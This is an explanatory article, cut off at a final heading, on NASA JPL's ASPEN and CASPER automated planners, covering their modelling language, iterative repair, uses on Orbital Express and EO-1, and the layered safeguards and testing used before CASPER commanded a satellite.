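# ASPEN and CASPER, the automated spacecraft planners of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory

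## What the planners are for and which missions used them

ASPEN and CASPER are planning programs that the Artificial Intelligence Group at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) in California has developed since the late 1990s. Each takes a list of things people want a spacecraft to do and searches for a timed series of commands that will do them without breaking the spacecraft's operating rules. Engineers write these rules by hand, and neither program learns from data. ASPEN (Automated Scheduling and Planning Environment) runs mostly on the ground, before the events it plans for. CASPER (Continuous Activity Scheduling, Planning, Execution and Replanning) runs on board and revises the plan as the spacecraft carries it out.

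### From goals to commands

Scientists request observations, such as an image of a volcano or an hour of radar data, but a spacecraft accepts only low-level commands, such as switching on a heater or turning to a given angle. JPL describes the planning problem as translating these requests into commands, and most of the difficulty lies in producing a valid sequence, because activities can conflict. *Enabling and Enhancing Astrophysical Observations with Autonomous Systems* (Amini, Chien and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a space telescope that may be unable to point its mirror at a star and its antenna at Earth at the same time. A spacecraft also cannot power all its equipment at once. Usually, people on the ground resolve these conflicts with the help of software and send up a fixed list of timed commands.

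In *Using Artificial Intelligence Planning to Generate Antenna Tracking Plans*, Fisher, Estlin and colleagues (1998) used ASPEN to run a dish antenna that listens to distant spacecraft. Their work illustrates the basic terms of automated planning. The *goal* was to receive data from the probe Mars Global Surveyor between two given times. An *activity* is anything that occupies time and affects the system, from a broad request such as "track" down to a single command. The *model* is a written description of the equipment that lists the possible activities, what each breaks down into and what each needs. In the antenna model, preparing for a track breaks down into configuring the subsystems, pointing the dish, checking the pointing and a few other steps. Acquiring the signal occupies the receiver, requires the dish to be on target already, and changes the state of the signal to "acquired".

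Each of those requirements is a *constraint*. Constraints can concern order and timing, resources such as power or memory, or the state of a device. A *plan* is a set of activities, with start times and durations, meant to achieve the goals. A *conflict* is a place where the plan is incomplete or breaks a constraint.

Strictly speaking, *planning* means choosing which activities to include, while *scheduling* means giving those activities times and resources. Spacecraft work needs both. Adding a downlink to the plan brings in other activities, such as turning the antenna towards Earth, and each of them needs time and power that something else may already be using. The balance between planning and scheduling depends on the machine. Fisher and colleagues found that commanding a spacecraft mainly involves sharing out resources, while commanding a ground station mainly involves getting the steps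 in the right order.

ASPEN works in batches. It builds a plan from the model, the goals and the starting state, then removes conflicts one at a time, a method called iterative repair. It stops when no conflicts remain or the allotted time runs out. People can then read, change or reject the plan before the spacecraft carries it out. CASPER applies the same repair method to a plan already under way, using reports of what has happened to adjust the rest. This lets the spacecraft react quickly when it is out of contact with Earth, but people on the ground cannot review each revision before the spacecraft acts on it.

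### From one payload to a reusable program

The first mission to use this line of planners was DATA-CHASER, a set of solar instruments built by students at the University of Colorado and flown on the space shuttle in August 1997. JPL supplied its planner, called DCAPS. JPL reported that DCAPS cut the effort of commanding the payload by 80% and raised the science return by 40% compared with sequences made by hand, but these are the developers' own figures for one short flight.

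DCAPS served a single payload. JPL complained that automated planners at the time were each one-of-a-kind applications that took substantial effort to build, so it designed ASPEN, which dates from 1997, as a framework. The planning program stays the same from mission to mission, and only the model changes. An engineer can edit the model without recompiling the program.

Adapting ASPEN to a new use seems to have required little new planning code. The antenna planner took about one work-year to build, most of it spent gathering knowledge from experts and writing the model. A decade later, the team planning Orbital Express, a satellite-servicing mission, reported that it needed no mission-specific planning code. It added only a keyword to the ASPEN Modeling Language (AML), in which engineers write the models.

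By the end of 1998, the antenna team was already working on CLEaR, an extension of ASPEN that would feed sensor readings back into the planner so it could revise a plan during a track. From about 1999, CASPER applied the same idea, continuous planning, to spacecraft.

### How much authority the planner had

To understand what ASPEN and CASPER did in practice, it is more useful to look at what each mission let the planner do than at JPL's early lists of applications. The nine entries on JPL's ASPEN page, for example, mix a radar survey that took place with an antenna prototype, research on teams of rovers and work on reusable launch vehicles.

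Some missions used ASPEN to help plan but not to control the spacecraft. In the Modified Antarctic Mapping Mission, the Canadian satellite RADARSAT-1 imaged Antarctica by radar in late 2000. ASPEN helped JPL's planners work out the observations in advance, and the Canadian Space Agency kept control of the satellite. Rosetta, the European Space Agency's comet orbiter, made much greater use of ASPEN, which was the basis for JPL's scheduler for the mission. JPL describes the work as scheduling activities and managing data, and the European agency's own controllers commanded the orbiter. Both were operational uses on science missions, but a bad plan still had to get past people before it could do any harm.

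ASPEN was also used in a demonstration of automated antenna operation at Goldstone in California. To set up a link by hand, an operator had to issue about 700 control directives and constantly watch several dozen displays. In the demonstration, ASPEN generated the command scripts for a prototype 34-metre station, and other software ran them. The team began with partial tracks in April 1998 and ran the station unattended for a day in May. In September, the station ran unattended for six days and handled all of Goldstone's scheduled coverage of Mars Global Surveyor, roughly 13 hours a day.

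Fisher and colleagues report that the script generator performed flawlessly and that on a representative day the station collected over 90% of the transmitted data frames, on a par with staffed stations. But their breakdown of that day shows that the station collected only 75% of frames in the first segment, which lasted nearly three hours, and 23% in the last, which lasted more than three and a half. These rates are hard to reconcile with the overall figure unless most of the day's frames came in between. They attribute the losses to the atmosphere, since the probe was low in the sky at both ends of the day. If so, the planner was not at fault. The prototype also had no equipment for transmitting, so nothing ASPEN did there could send a wrong command to a spacecraft.

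CASPER was the planner used to command spacecraft directly. The main example is NASA's Earth Observing One satellite (EO-1), which carried CASPER as part of the Autonomous Sciencecraft Experiment software. In the talk *AI for Science (Space)*, Chien (2025), the head of JPL's group, dates that work from 2003 to 2017. Three Corner Sat, a group of small student-built satellites, was also meant to carry CASPER, but the mission ended at deployment in December 2004, before the planner could do anything. IPEX, a cubesat (a satellite built from units ten centimetres on a side), had an onboard planner that extended the work on CASPER and, according to Amini and colleagues, ran the payload autonomously for a year. IPEX was a technology experiment, and the planner's authority covered the payload.

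### Orbital Express

Orbital Express falls between these cases because ASPEN wrote the daily plans for a real and rather dangerous mission, and people inspected them before sending the commands. DARPA, the US defence research agency, flew the mission to test whether one satellite could service another. It launched on 8 March 2007 and ended on 22 July. Boeing's ASTRO spacecraft carried a robotic arm, a spare battery, a spare computer and a propellant pump for servicing Ball Aerospace's NextSat. NextSat had no thrusters, so only ASTRO could manoeuvre to avoid a collision. JPL staff assigned the communication windows, monitored power and memory, and sent the commands to ASTRO. The fullest account is that team's paper, *Leveraging Multiple Artificial Intelligence Techniques to Improve the Responsiveness in Operations Planning* (Knight, Chouinard and colleagues, 2014).

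Scheduling was hard because nobody knew how long the central tasks would take. One aim of the mission was to find out how long it takes to pump propellant from one spacecraft to another. Yet the team had to book communication time weeks ahead, on networks shared with many other missions. Air Force ground stations offered high bandwidth but saw the spacecraft for only about five minutes at a time. NASA's relay satellites were nearly always in view but carried less data. A booked pass could be cancelled within hours of the deadline for the daily plan, and the operating procedures could change just as late. Each day's plan required checking hundreds of constraints against thousands of actions, which the team considered infeasible by hand, however many people it had.

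The team therefore planned twice, first about four weeks ahead and again the day before. The long-term plan allowed for the worst case. If a transfer would probably take 20 minutes but might take an hour, the plan reserved an hour. The team also requested more passes than it needed, because it expected to lose a fifth of them. The short-term plan used the confirmed passes and whatever the team had learned by then.

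For the long-term plan, the team added a keyword to AML, "uncertain", to mark a quantity whose possible values they knew but whose actual value they did not. If purging a pump line could take one or two attempts, and a device could be idle, transmitting or off, ASPEN produced a complete plan for each of the 2 × 3 = 6 combinations. The team kept the number of plans down by assuming that an unknown quantity has the same value every time it comes up, so if the first purge of the day needs two attempts, the rest will too. Without this assumption, ten purges of one or two attempts each would need 2¹⁰ = 1,024 plans instead of two. The assumption is reasonable for a pump, but none of the plans would have covered a day on which some purges took one attempt and others took two.

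The team used the keyword sparingly, and the largest set ever produced was 32 plans. They listed the alternatives partly because operations staff did not trust more compact mathematical treatments of uncertainty. Staff could inspect a list of every way the day might go, and show it to others when they had to justify a booking. ASPEN merged the alternatives into one set of requests, which looked odd because it might include more than a single spacecraft could use. When the network refused a request, the team either replanned the alternatives that depended on it or accepted the risk.

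Changing procedures required a different tool, a small parser that turned each procedure into an AML model. Engineers wrote the procedures as tables in Microsoft Word, in language almost as strict as a programming language. When a command needed a value that the parser could not supply, the parser deliberately inserted an undefined variable so that the model would not load until someone had dealt with the missing value. ASPEN's own parser also caught badly formed commands, which led to corrections in many procedures. Chouinard, Knight and colleagues report in *An ASPEN Application* that procedures nested inside other procedures still needed checking by hand, and that the team sometimes had to edit the generated model because the table had left out a choice point.

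Each morning the planners received a list of the passes they had lost to other spacecraft and any offered in exchange. Even one minute of lost contact could matter. The planners judged whether the day's procedure could still go ahead, adjusted its model, moved it to fit the new passes and had ASPEN repair the plan. They also booked most relay-satellite time at this stage, after the cost of unused bookings had become a problem.

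Orbital Express met all its success criteria, and Knight and colleagues say that no misconfigured commands were sent to the spacecraft. The flight director estimated that ASPEN had shortened the mission by 26%, halved the daily staff needed to produce plans and cut planning errors (staff mistakes about which plans to run that day) by 35%. The team put the saving at $10.4 million, mostly from the shorter mission, against less than $1 million for the planning system. These figures all rest on one person's estimate of how the mission would have gone without ASPEN. Each major experiment ran only once, and there was no hand-planned version of the mission for comparison. The clean command record is firmer evidence, but it reflects the work of both the planner and the people who checked its work.

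### Are they still in use?

JPL's ASPEN page doesn't show whether the planner is still in use. It is undated and lists its funding source as "NASA Code S", a name for the space science office that NASA dropped in its 2004 reorganisation. NASA's 2024 inventory of active AI uses is better evidence, as it includes the "ASPEN Mission Planner". The entry doesn't prove that ASPEN is in operation, however, because many of the activities submitted were still in formulation or development, according to NASA's *AI Inventory* page for 2026. If ASPEN is in daily operation anywhere, the Deep Space Network is a likely place. Chouinard and colleagues described ASPEN as in research and use there to share out antennas among more than 60 missions, and JPL still lists the network's scheduling software as a current project.

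CASPER appears to be retired. NASA did not include it among the uses it named for 2024. *Planning, scheduling, and execution on the Moon* (Rabideau, Dhamani and colleagues, 2025) mentions that it flew on EO-1, whose autonomous operations ended in 2017. The newest titles in the group's publication list on BibBase concern lunar rovers, satellite constellations and instruments that choose their own targets, and none mentions ASPEN or CASPER.

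Newer programs from the same group have taken over much of the work. CLASP, which descends from ASPEN, makes long-range schedules for instruments that sweep out a strip of ground as they pass over it. Chouinard and colleagues mention an ASPEN hybrid "being built for compressed, large-scale activity planning", which is nearly what CLASP's initials stand for. They expected to use it on DESDynI, a proposed radar mission that was a forerunner of the US-Indian radar satellite NISAR. Chien lists NISAR and the Earth-observing instruments ECOSTRESS, OCO-3 and EMIT as missions with automated scheduling, but doesn't specify which planner each uses. Eagle Eye schedules observations for agile Earth-observing satellites, which can turn to look at a target.

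MEXEC is the closest thing to a successor to CASPER, because it both plans on board and carries out the plan. JPL had scheduled a demonstration on the small space telescope ASTERIA for late 2019, and now lists it as a past project which showed that MEXEC can be integrated and used for spacecraft operations. MEXEC is next due to be used on CADRE, a team of three lunar rovers and a base station. An automatically elected member of the team plans for all four and hands over each task about five seconds before it is due to start. The rover that receives the task checks it against its own condition and can delay it or declare it failed, which makes the leader replan. MEXEC inserts tasks in order of priority, whereas CASPER repaired a flawed plan. Rabideau and colleagues expected CADRE to fly in 2025 or 2026. In September 2026, *Exploring the Moon will require rovers that can think for themselves*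 (Kanjumba, 2026) still described the three-rover mission in the future tense. The current example of onboard planning in regular use is the Perseverance rover on Mars, which has used its own planner since 2023.

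## How a plan is built, repaired and revised in flight

The planning engine that CASPER used on EO-1 derives from ASPEN (Tran, Chien and colleagues, 2004, *Flight Software Issues in Onboard Automated Planning*), so much of what is true of ASPEN's models and repairs also applies to CASPER.

### What a model contains

An AML model has seven kinds of component, which Rabideau, Knight and colleagues describe in *Iterative Repair Planning for Spacecraft Operations Using the ASPEN System*. The central kind is the *activity*. Each activity has *parameters*, variables with a limited range of values, such as a start time, a duration or a camera target. *Parameter dependencies* link parameters by a formula. For example, an activity's end time is its start time plus its duration. *Temporal constraints* restrict the order and spacing of two activities. For example, a warm-up may have to end between one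 second and five minutes before an instrument is used.

*Resources* are quantities with upper and lower limits. An activity uses up a depletable resource, such as fuel or memory, but uses a non-depletable one, such as power, only until the activity ends. *State variables* record conditions, such as whether a switch is on, warming or off, and list which changes are allowed. *Reservations* are activities' requirements for resources and state variables, such as ten watts of power or an open camera cover.

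Sherwood, Govindjee and colleagues, in *Using ASPEN to Automate EO-1 Activity Planning*, describe a model they wrote before the satellite's launch. Each image takes 24 seconds and fills about 19 of the recorder's 40 gigabits. Before each image, the satellite has to change its pointing mode, fix its solar array in position, open the camera's aperture and switch to a high data rate. Afterwards it closes the aperture, records one second of calibration data and restores the other settings. The model represents one image as 14 activities, with constraints that extend from five minutes before the image to one minute after it.

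An engineer who knew nothing about ASPEN's algorithms wrote the EO-1 model, about 700 lines long, in three weeks. Some things were hard to express in AML, such as the satellite's power supply. EO-1 runs on its solar array in sunlight, on its batteries in the Earth's shadow and on both in partial light, and the team could not easily combine this with the way the batteries charge and discharge. ASPEN checks a plan only against the model, so if the model simplifies the power supply, ASPEN can accept a plan that the satellite doesn't have the power to carry out.

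### Repairing one conflict at a time

Missing pieces count as conflicts, so a bare list of goals is a plan with many conflicts. The same procedure can therefore build a new plan or repair an old one.

Rabideau and colleagues distinguish ten types of conflict. Four are gaps: a broad activity that ASPEN hasn't yet broken down into steps, a parameter without a value, a required activity missing from the plan, and a reservation not yet assigned to a particular resource. Two are broken relationships, one between parameters and the other between the times of two activities. The other four are resource and state violations, such as too much power in use at once, a full memory, a camera that is off when an activity needs it on, or a forbidden change of state.

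The repair loop runs as follows:

1. Choose one conflict.
2. Choose a way to repair it. ASPEN can move, add or delete an activity, break it down into detailed steps or undo that breakdown, make or cancel a reservation, connect or disconnect a temporal constraint, or change a parameter.
3. Choose the activity to change and fill in the particulars, such as its start time, duration and resources.
4. Make the change, recompute its effects on the rest of the plan, draw up the new list of conflicts and start again.

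The type of conflict narrows the choice of repairs. If the plan uses too much power at some moment, only the activities running then can be the cause, and moving one of them may help. If the memory is full, every earlier activity that stored data has contributed. Moving one of them may help, and so may adding a downlink to free space.

ASPEN uses heuristics (rules of thumb) to rank the many remaining choices and discard the poor ones. Its standard heuristics start with conflicts that call for new activities and leave clashes over resources and states until later. For most types of conflict, they rank moving an activity first and adding one second, and only occasionally choose to delete one, since it might be a goal or something that another activity needs. When ASPEN picks a start time, it looks first for times that create no new conflicts, then for times that create only a few. Each heuristic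 has a confidence level that sets how often ASPEN follows it. When ASPEN doesn't follow one and has no other to use, it chooses at random.

### An invented example

Suppose a spacecraft can draw at most 25 W, and its plan begins at 0 s and contains two activities. The camera draws 10 W from 100 to 160 s, the only time its target is in view. A downlink draws 20 W from 120 to 180 s, during a ground pass that is already under way at 0 s and ends at 230 s. The camera also needs a 55 s warm-up, which draws 15 W and must end between 1 s and 5 minutes before the camera comes on.

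The plan has two conflicts. It contains no warm-up, and the camera and the downlink together draw 30 W from 120 to 160 s. ASPEN usually adds the missing activity first. The warm-up has to end by 99 s, so ASPEN might place it from 40 to 95 s, when nothing else is drawing power.

ASPEN would normally try to fix the remaining power conflict by moving an activity. The camera can't move, so the downlink has to. If it started before 160 s, it would overlap with the warm-up or the camera and exceed the power limit. If it started after 170 s, it would still be running when the pass ended. ASPEN therefore moves it to start between 160 and 170 s, and the plan has no conflicts left.

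The order of repairs matters here. If ASPEN had dealt with the power conflict first, it could have moved the downlink to the interval from 20 to 80 s, well clear of the camera. But this would have left no gap long enough for the warm-up, so ASPEN would have had to move the downlink again.

### The price of speed

ASPEN works on a single plan and keeps no record of earlier versions or of the repairs it has tried. It also gives every activity a definite start time, so it can quickly add up how much power or memory the plan uses at any moment. JPL had developed this fast style of search for DCAPS. Sherwood and colleagues found that ASPEN, running on a late-1990s workstation, took 3.53 seconds to produce a conflict-free schedule of 162 activities for EO-1. Adding three images at random times created 34 conflicts, which ASPEN cleared in 1.54 seconds.

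ASPEN gains this speed by giving up any guarantee of finding a plan. It may never try the right combination of changes, and it may repeat a change that has already failed to help. A valid plan may therefore exist even if ASPEN runs out of time before finding one. Rabideau and colleagues judged from experience that a guarantee wasn't worth the extra computation.

The random choices also mean that ASPEN can produce different plans from the same request. This makes it harder to test, because one good plan doesn't show that the next run will also produce a good one.

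### How CASPER revises a running plan

In *Using Iterative Repair to Improve the Responsiveness of Planning and Scheduling*, Chien, Knight and colleagues (2000) describe a three-step cycle. CASPER first adds any new goals and any reports from the spacecraft, such as an activity that has finished late or a battery that is lower than expected. It then projects the effects through the rest of the plan, which reveals any new conflicts, and finally repairs them.

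Chien, Knight and colleagues had tried this on a simulated comet lander in an earlier paper, *Using Iterative Repair to Increase the Responsiveness of Planning and Scheduling*. When one of the lander's two ovens failed, CASPER moved the remaining samples to the other. When data compressed less well than expected and threatened to fill the memory, CASPER added a transmission to the orbiter. When drilling ran late, it postponed the oven experiment. Dropping samples would also have solved the first two problems, but CASPER tries moving and adding activities before it deletes any.

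The spacecraft keeps following the old plan while CASPER works on a repair, so CASPER might move an activity that has already begun by the time the repair is finished. To prevent this, CASPER may not change anything in the commitment window, which covers the next few seconds of the plan. Each repair must also finish within the length of the window.

In the invented example, suppose the downlink is due to start at 168 s and the window is 5 seconds long. At 150 s, the ground station reports that the pass will end at 226 s instead of 230 s. CASPER projects a 2-second overrun and moves the downlink to start by 166 s. If the report had arrived at 165 s, the downlink would already have been inside the window, and the spacecraft would have lost the last 2 seconds of data.

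A longer window gives CASPER more time to find a good repair, but the spacecraft may spend more time following a plan with a known flaw. Chien and colleagues thought the right balance would depend on the application. The window also can't help when an activity fails after CASPER has committed to it, as happened on EO-1.

The planner and the software that carries out the plan could also interfere with each other by changing the plan at the same time. To avoid this, CASPER puts new goals, reports from the spacecraft, repair requests and commitments in a queue, and the planner finishes one before it starts the next. For example, a battery reading can't alter the plan halfway through a repair, and the execution software can't commit an activity while the planner is working on it.

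CASPER plans in detail only for the near future. It considers broad goals however far away they are, but ignores detailed goals and minor conflicts until their time approaches. A detailed plan for the distant future would probably have to change, so working one out early would waste scarce computing time.

The version of CASPER that Chien and colleagues tested in 2000 could respond to surprises only when an activity started or ended, because its model couldn't predict the spacecraft's state if an activity stopped partway through. It also handled setbacks better than opportunities. If drilling finished early, there was no conflict to prompt CASPER to use the spare time for more science. The team was working on ways to improve plans that had no conflicts. By version 2.0, CASPER could also consider urgency, importance and approaching deadlines during execution, according to NASA Tech Briefs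 (2007).

### Comparison with the Remote Agent

Chien and colleagues contrasted CASPER with the Remote Agent, which controlled NASA's Deep Space 1 probe during an experiment in May 1999. The Remote Agent planned in batches, each covering a fixed period. Chien and colleagues wrote that it took about 4 hours to produce a 3-day plan, using about a quarter of the probe's 25 MHz processor.

The 4-hour figure was probably a preflight estimate, since the team's earlier paper gives it as the time the planner was expected to need. In the experiment's validation report, *Remote Agent Experiment*, Bernard, Gamble and colleagues put the time at 50 to 90 minutes per plan. The plans may also have been smaller than expected, because the main flight test had shrunk from six days to two, as Nayak, Bernard and colleagues (1999) explain in *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment*. Even 50 minutes is far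 longer than the seconds CASPER was meant to take, but CASPER's early tests ran on much faster computers.

The Remote Agent could handle some surprises without a new plan, however. Its plans left some freedom in when activities started and ended, so small delays did no harm. It could also deal with many faults itself, for instance by resetting a device. If none of this worked, it discarded the plan, put the spacecraft on standby and waited for a new plan. CASPER's plans have fixed times, so even a short delay can cause a conflict. CASPER therefore depends on repairing conflicts quickly.

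The Remote Agent's planner searched by backtracking, undoing its latest decision and trying another whenever it reached a dead end. Jónsson, Morris and colleagues proved in *Planning in Interplanetary Space* (2000) that the underlying method can find a plan whenever one exists. But the basic planner couldn't produce the plans needed for the flight, and the extra search rules that made it fast enough also removed the guarantee. After testing the final two-day scenario, Nayak and colleagues estimated that the planner would fail to find a plan at about 0.5% of possible start times. So ASPEN and CASPER gave up less in practice by using a search without that guarantee than the theory might suggest.

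### The simulated comet lander

The 2000 paper also reports a larger test of CASPER, based on ST4/Champollion, a proposed mission to the comet Tempel 1. The simulated lander had about 80 hours on the surface to drill three holes and take samples at three depths in each. It was to use its ovens to heat the samples from two of the holes and send the results to an orbiter.

Chien and colleagues varied the conditions at random. Drilling took 30 minutes and drew 40 W on average, each with a standard deviation of 10%. The transmission rate and the times to heat a sample and cool an oven also had a standard deviation of 10%. Data compression was less predictable, with a standard deviation of 25%, and each oven had a 50% chance of failing at some point. In an average run, the simulator sent about 18,000 updates, mostly battery readings, and 86 of them caused conflicts that needed a repair.

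The team compared CASPER with two other methods. One made a single plan at the start and followed it whatever happened. The other stopped everything when an activity failed and made a new plan from scratch. They ran all three methods with best-guess estimates of times and resources, and again with pessimistic estimates. The overall averages were as follows:

| Method | Invalid commands | Science goals achieved | Time to correct the plan |
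|---|---|---|---|
| CASPER | 2.4 | 20.1 | 1.1 s |
| Fixed plan | 54.8 | 2.2 | never corrected |
| Replanning from scratch | 18.0 | 13.7 (printed as 6.7) | 20.1 s |

The paper's overall figure for goals achieved by replanning from scratch, 6.722, seems to be a mistake. The separate figures for best-guess and pessimistic estimates average 13.722, and every other overall figure matches the average of its two parts. If 13.722 is correct, CASPER achieved about 1.5 times as many goals as replanning from scratch, not three times as many.

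CASPER's own score is also suspect, because with best-guess estimates it achieved an average of 24.677 goals, although the paper gives the number originally submitted as 24. For both CASPER and replanning from scratch, the number of invalid commands and the number of goals achieved are each about 1.597 times as high with best-guess estimates as with pessimistic ones. The fixed plan's goals show the same ratio. Separate random simulations would be very unlikely to agree so closely. The team may have rescaled some of the results, which could also explain the score above 24, but the paper doesn't mention any rescaling.

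It's also unclear why replanning from scratch did so much worse than CASPER. Chien and colleagues blame the time it took for both the missed goals and the invalid commands. But the lander carried out no activities during replanning, and 86 pauses of 20 seconds add up to less than half an hour out of 80 hours. If the simulation ran in real time, this seems too little to explain why the lander achieved nearly a third fewer goals than it did with CASPER. The simulator could skip ahead, so the delays may have used up more simulated time than they would have taken on a real comet, but the paper doesn't give the speed of the simulated clock.

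The comparison with the fixed plan shows a larger difference, but it is less informative because the simulated lander kept putting samples into failed ovens. On a real spacecraft, fault protection would normally have stopped the plan, and the spacecraft would have waited for help from the ground. The test therefore gives good reason to think that repairing a plan is faster than starting again, but only a rough idea of how much more science repair would produce.

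The 1.1-second average was measured on a 359 MHz workstation, so it doesn't show how fast CASPER would be in flight. According to Tech Briefs, the onboard software on EO-1 took about an hour to analyse an image and respond to it, but planning was only part of that time.

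## Clearing CASPER to command a satellite, and what went wrong in flight

CASPER had its longest trial on EO-1, which NASA launched in November 2000 to try out new instruments. These included two cameras, the Advanced Land Imager and Hyperion, which records each scene in 220 wavelength bands. The mission cost over $100 million, but the satellite had met its original goals by January 2002, before it carried any of the Autonomous Sciencecraft Experiment (ASE). In ASE, one set of programs analysed images on board, CASPER planned the satellite's activities, and the Spacecraft Command Language (SCL) turned those activities into commands.

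### From cloud detection to full control

JPL gave ASE control in stages. In March 2003 the satellite ran only the cloud-detection program. In May the team checked that SCL's commands reached the satellite's own flight software, and in July the satellite carried out plans that CASPER had made on the ground. The team uploaded the full software package in August. In October CASPER, now running on board, commanded an instrument calibration and a downlink.

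The first attempt to take an image, on 19 November, failed. According to JPL's *Space Technology 6 Technology Validation Report*, ASE and the imaging together used so much processor time that a routine memory task missed its 8-second deadline, and the processor restarted. A fault monitor then switched off the data recorder, which wiped ASE's code and logs. CASPER's first successful image came on 8 January 2004.

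The next step was to let the content of one image decide the next target. Cichy, Chien and colleagues date the first such reaction to April 2004 in *Validating the Autonomous EO-1 Science Agent*. But JPL's flight log records a success on 17 March, when ASE checked an image of the Great Sand Dunes for cloud and then had the satellite image Port-au-Prince. According to NASA, ASE detected heat from Mount Erebus, a volcano in Antarctica, on 7 May and ordered another image for several hours later.

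By 14 May ASE had done each of four tasks five times: taking an image, downlinking it, choosing which data to keep, and choosing a new target. When ASE was meant to delete cloudy images, the team replaced the deletion with a dummy activity so they could check its decision against the image. The mission adopted ASE as its main operating system that November, and ASE ran the satellite full time from January 2005.

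### The operating record

ASE ran the satellite until 2017, controlling everything except changes of orbit. JPL gives final totals of 67,104 images and 61,325 ground contacts, and JPL's *Autonomous Sciencecraft and Sensorweb* puts the number of commands at about 3 million. Patel says in *A Farewell to EO-1* that flight engineers needed 67 steps to get an image before ASE, but only one command stating a goal with it. NASA shut the satellite down on 30 March 2017 because it lacked fuel.

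Most of this work was carrying out requests from the ground. ASE ran an onboard science scenario only 1,470 times in the whole mission, and 257 of those runs produced a positive result.

Alerts from other satellites and ground instruments prompted far more observations. JPL linked these to EO-1 in a network called a sensorweb. Chien, Davies and colleagues (2020), in *Automated Volcano Monitoring Using Multiple Space and Ground Sensors*, report that over 13 years more than 160,000 alerts led to 9,050 EO-1 observations of about 218 volcanoes. JPL's totals list only 5,971 sensorweb images, so the two figures must be counted differently. When Nyamuragira erupted in the Democratic Republic of Congo in November 2006, conflict made it nearly impossible to inspect the lava on foot. NASA's *Nyamuragira Lava Flows* reports that the network scheduled satellite observations within days.

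More than 35% of the images triggered by volcano alerts showed active heat. JPL says this was over 100 times the rate for a satellite instrument that monitors continuously, though a camera pointed at suspected eruptions ought to find heat much more often than one that records everything. JPL also used ASPEN on the ground to schedule EO-1's observations. Improving ASPEN's model of Hyperion's temperature raised the imaging rate by a third.

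EO-1's yearly operating cost fell from $3.6 million in 2005 to $1.6 million in 2006, and the mission manager estimated that ASE accounted for about half of the saving. JPL claims that ASE increased the science return per downlink more than 100 times. That figure comes from dividing the 97,350 megabytes that the instruments collected by the 837 megabytes that ASE sent down. It measures how much ASE condensed the data, and would equal the gain in science only if the summaries were worth as much to scientists as the full images.

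### Four chances to stop a bad command

CASPER worked on a scale of tens of minutes and passed its activities to SCL, which worked on a scale of seconds. SCL expanded each activity into commands. Before sending a command, it checked that the spacecraft was in the right state. It later checked that the command had arrived and, after a suitable delay, that it had taken effect. SCL didn't always have fresh enough data for these checks, so the team left out several of them for commands with critical timing.

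The commands then passed through software called the bridge to the flight software, which treated them like commands from the ground. The flight software's fault protection could reject a dangerous command from any source or put the satellite into a safe state. Operators could order the bridge to block ASE's commands or shut ASE down altogether. As a further precaution, ASE ran on the data recorder's processor instead of the main spacecraft computer (Chien, Sherwood and colleagues, 2005, *Using Autonomy Flight Software to Improve Science Return on Earth Observing One*).

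Tran, Chien and colleagues, in *Safe Agents in Space*, show how these layers dealt with particular hazards. One was that an instrument might overheat if it stayed on too long. The limit for Hyperion was 19 minutes. There were four safeguards:

1. Operators looked for a switch-off command after every switch-on command and checked that the gap was within the limit.
2. CASPER's model broke the observation down into switching on and switching off, no further apart than the limit.
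3. SCL timed the instrument and switched it off if it had been on too long.
4. Fault protection shut the instrument down if it had been on too long. It also monitored Hyperion's temperature and shut it down if it got too hot.

The first two safeguards apply to the plan, so they can't help if the satellite never carries out the switch-off command, whereas SCL's timer can. But if the 19-minute limit were too long, every safeguard that relied on it would act too late, and only the temperature reading would reveal the problem. The team didn't consider fault protection foolproof either, and wanted ASE never to rely on it.

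### Building and reviewing the models

CASPER and SCL each had a model of EO-1. CASPER's was broader and predicted how the satellite's state would change, while SCL's was more detailed but mostly described the current state. The team built both models from the documents for EO-1, which people had already operated for three years.

For each new type of goal, the team first studied reports of past observations to find out which activities the goal needed. They took the limits on those activities from operations documents and the operators' timing spreadsheets. They also consulted the list of fault monitors, reasoning that an acceptable plan shouldn't trigger any of them.

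CASPER then produced command sequences for past requests, and the team compared them with the sequences that people had written. If two commands came in a different order, the model might lack a rule. The team also fed recorded data from the satellite into a copy of ASE on the ground to check whether each command's real effects matched the predicted ones. They repeated this until the differences disappeared. The method works well for rules that past operations revealed, but it can't uncover a rule that matters only in a situation the satellite has never been in.

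EO-1's engineers and operators next checked the models for wrong values and assumptions. Finally, specialists in each part of the satellite, such as power, navigation and the recorder, listed the ways ASE could harm the satellite. The team considered safeguards for each hazard at all four levels and built every safeguard that took a reasonable amount of effort.

### Testing

The team had little time and money for testing, so they concentrated on safety. Cichy and colleagues would accept a missed image but not a threat to the satellite. Each test simulated seven days of operations. The tests varied 36 parameters, such as the position of a camera cover or the length of a ground contact. With only two values for each, one normal and one faulty, there are 2³⁶ combinations, or over 68 billion. At two hours per test, a single computer would need about 16 million years to try them all. According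 to JPL's later report, there were 38 parameters, which makes the number of combinations four times larger, and the team had time for about 2,400 generated tests.

A model checker, which searches a system's possible behaviours for one that breaks a stated property, is one way to deal with such numbers. The ASE team instead started from the most likely course of events and varied it. Cichy and colleagues describe three sets of tests:

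- The baseline set followed the expected routine. The satellite turned to a target, took an image and turned back. After at most five images, which filled the recorder, it sent down the data and cleared the recorder.
- The stochastic set drew parameters at random from bell curves around their normal values. About 95% of the values fell within a range the team considered acceptable. For example, the satellite normally spends 30 minutes of each orbit in the Earth's shadow, and the acceptable range was 5 minutes either way. Some tests deliberately favoured values outside such ranges.
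- The environmental set added surprises. The simulator varied the satellite's initial state and the effects of commands, and could change any parameter at any moment, whether or not ASE had done anything to cause it.

Before a new version of ASE could fly, it had to run for a set amount of simulated time on each kind of test platform without a known failure:

| Platform | What it could test | Simulated time required |
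|---|---|---|
| Linux and Solaris workstations | The models, but not timing | 1 year |
| GESPAC single-board computers | ASE on the flight operating system | 1 month |
| Flight testbeds | ASE on hardware closer to the satellite's | 1 week |

Tests on the flight testbeds were the most realistic but the shortest, because a testbed took a real week to simulate a week, the length of one test case. Workstations could run faster than real time, and the team used them for nearly all of the more than six years of operations it simulated in the first six months.

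On the workstations, a simulator checked the timing, states and resources of ASE's activities against CASPER's own model, so it could show that ASE had broken a rule but not that the rule was wrong. The team could learn more from a separate safety monitor, whose developers did not know either model. The monitor read the actual spacecraft commands and checked whether they broke any safety or operating rules. Those rules came from the same reviews as the rules in the models, so the monitor could catch a rule that someone had coded badly but not one that the reviewers had missed.

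### How independent were the layers?

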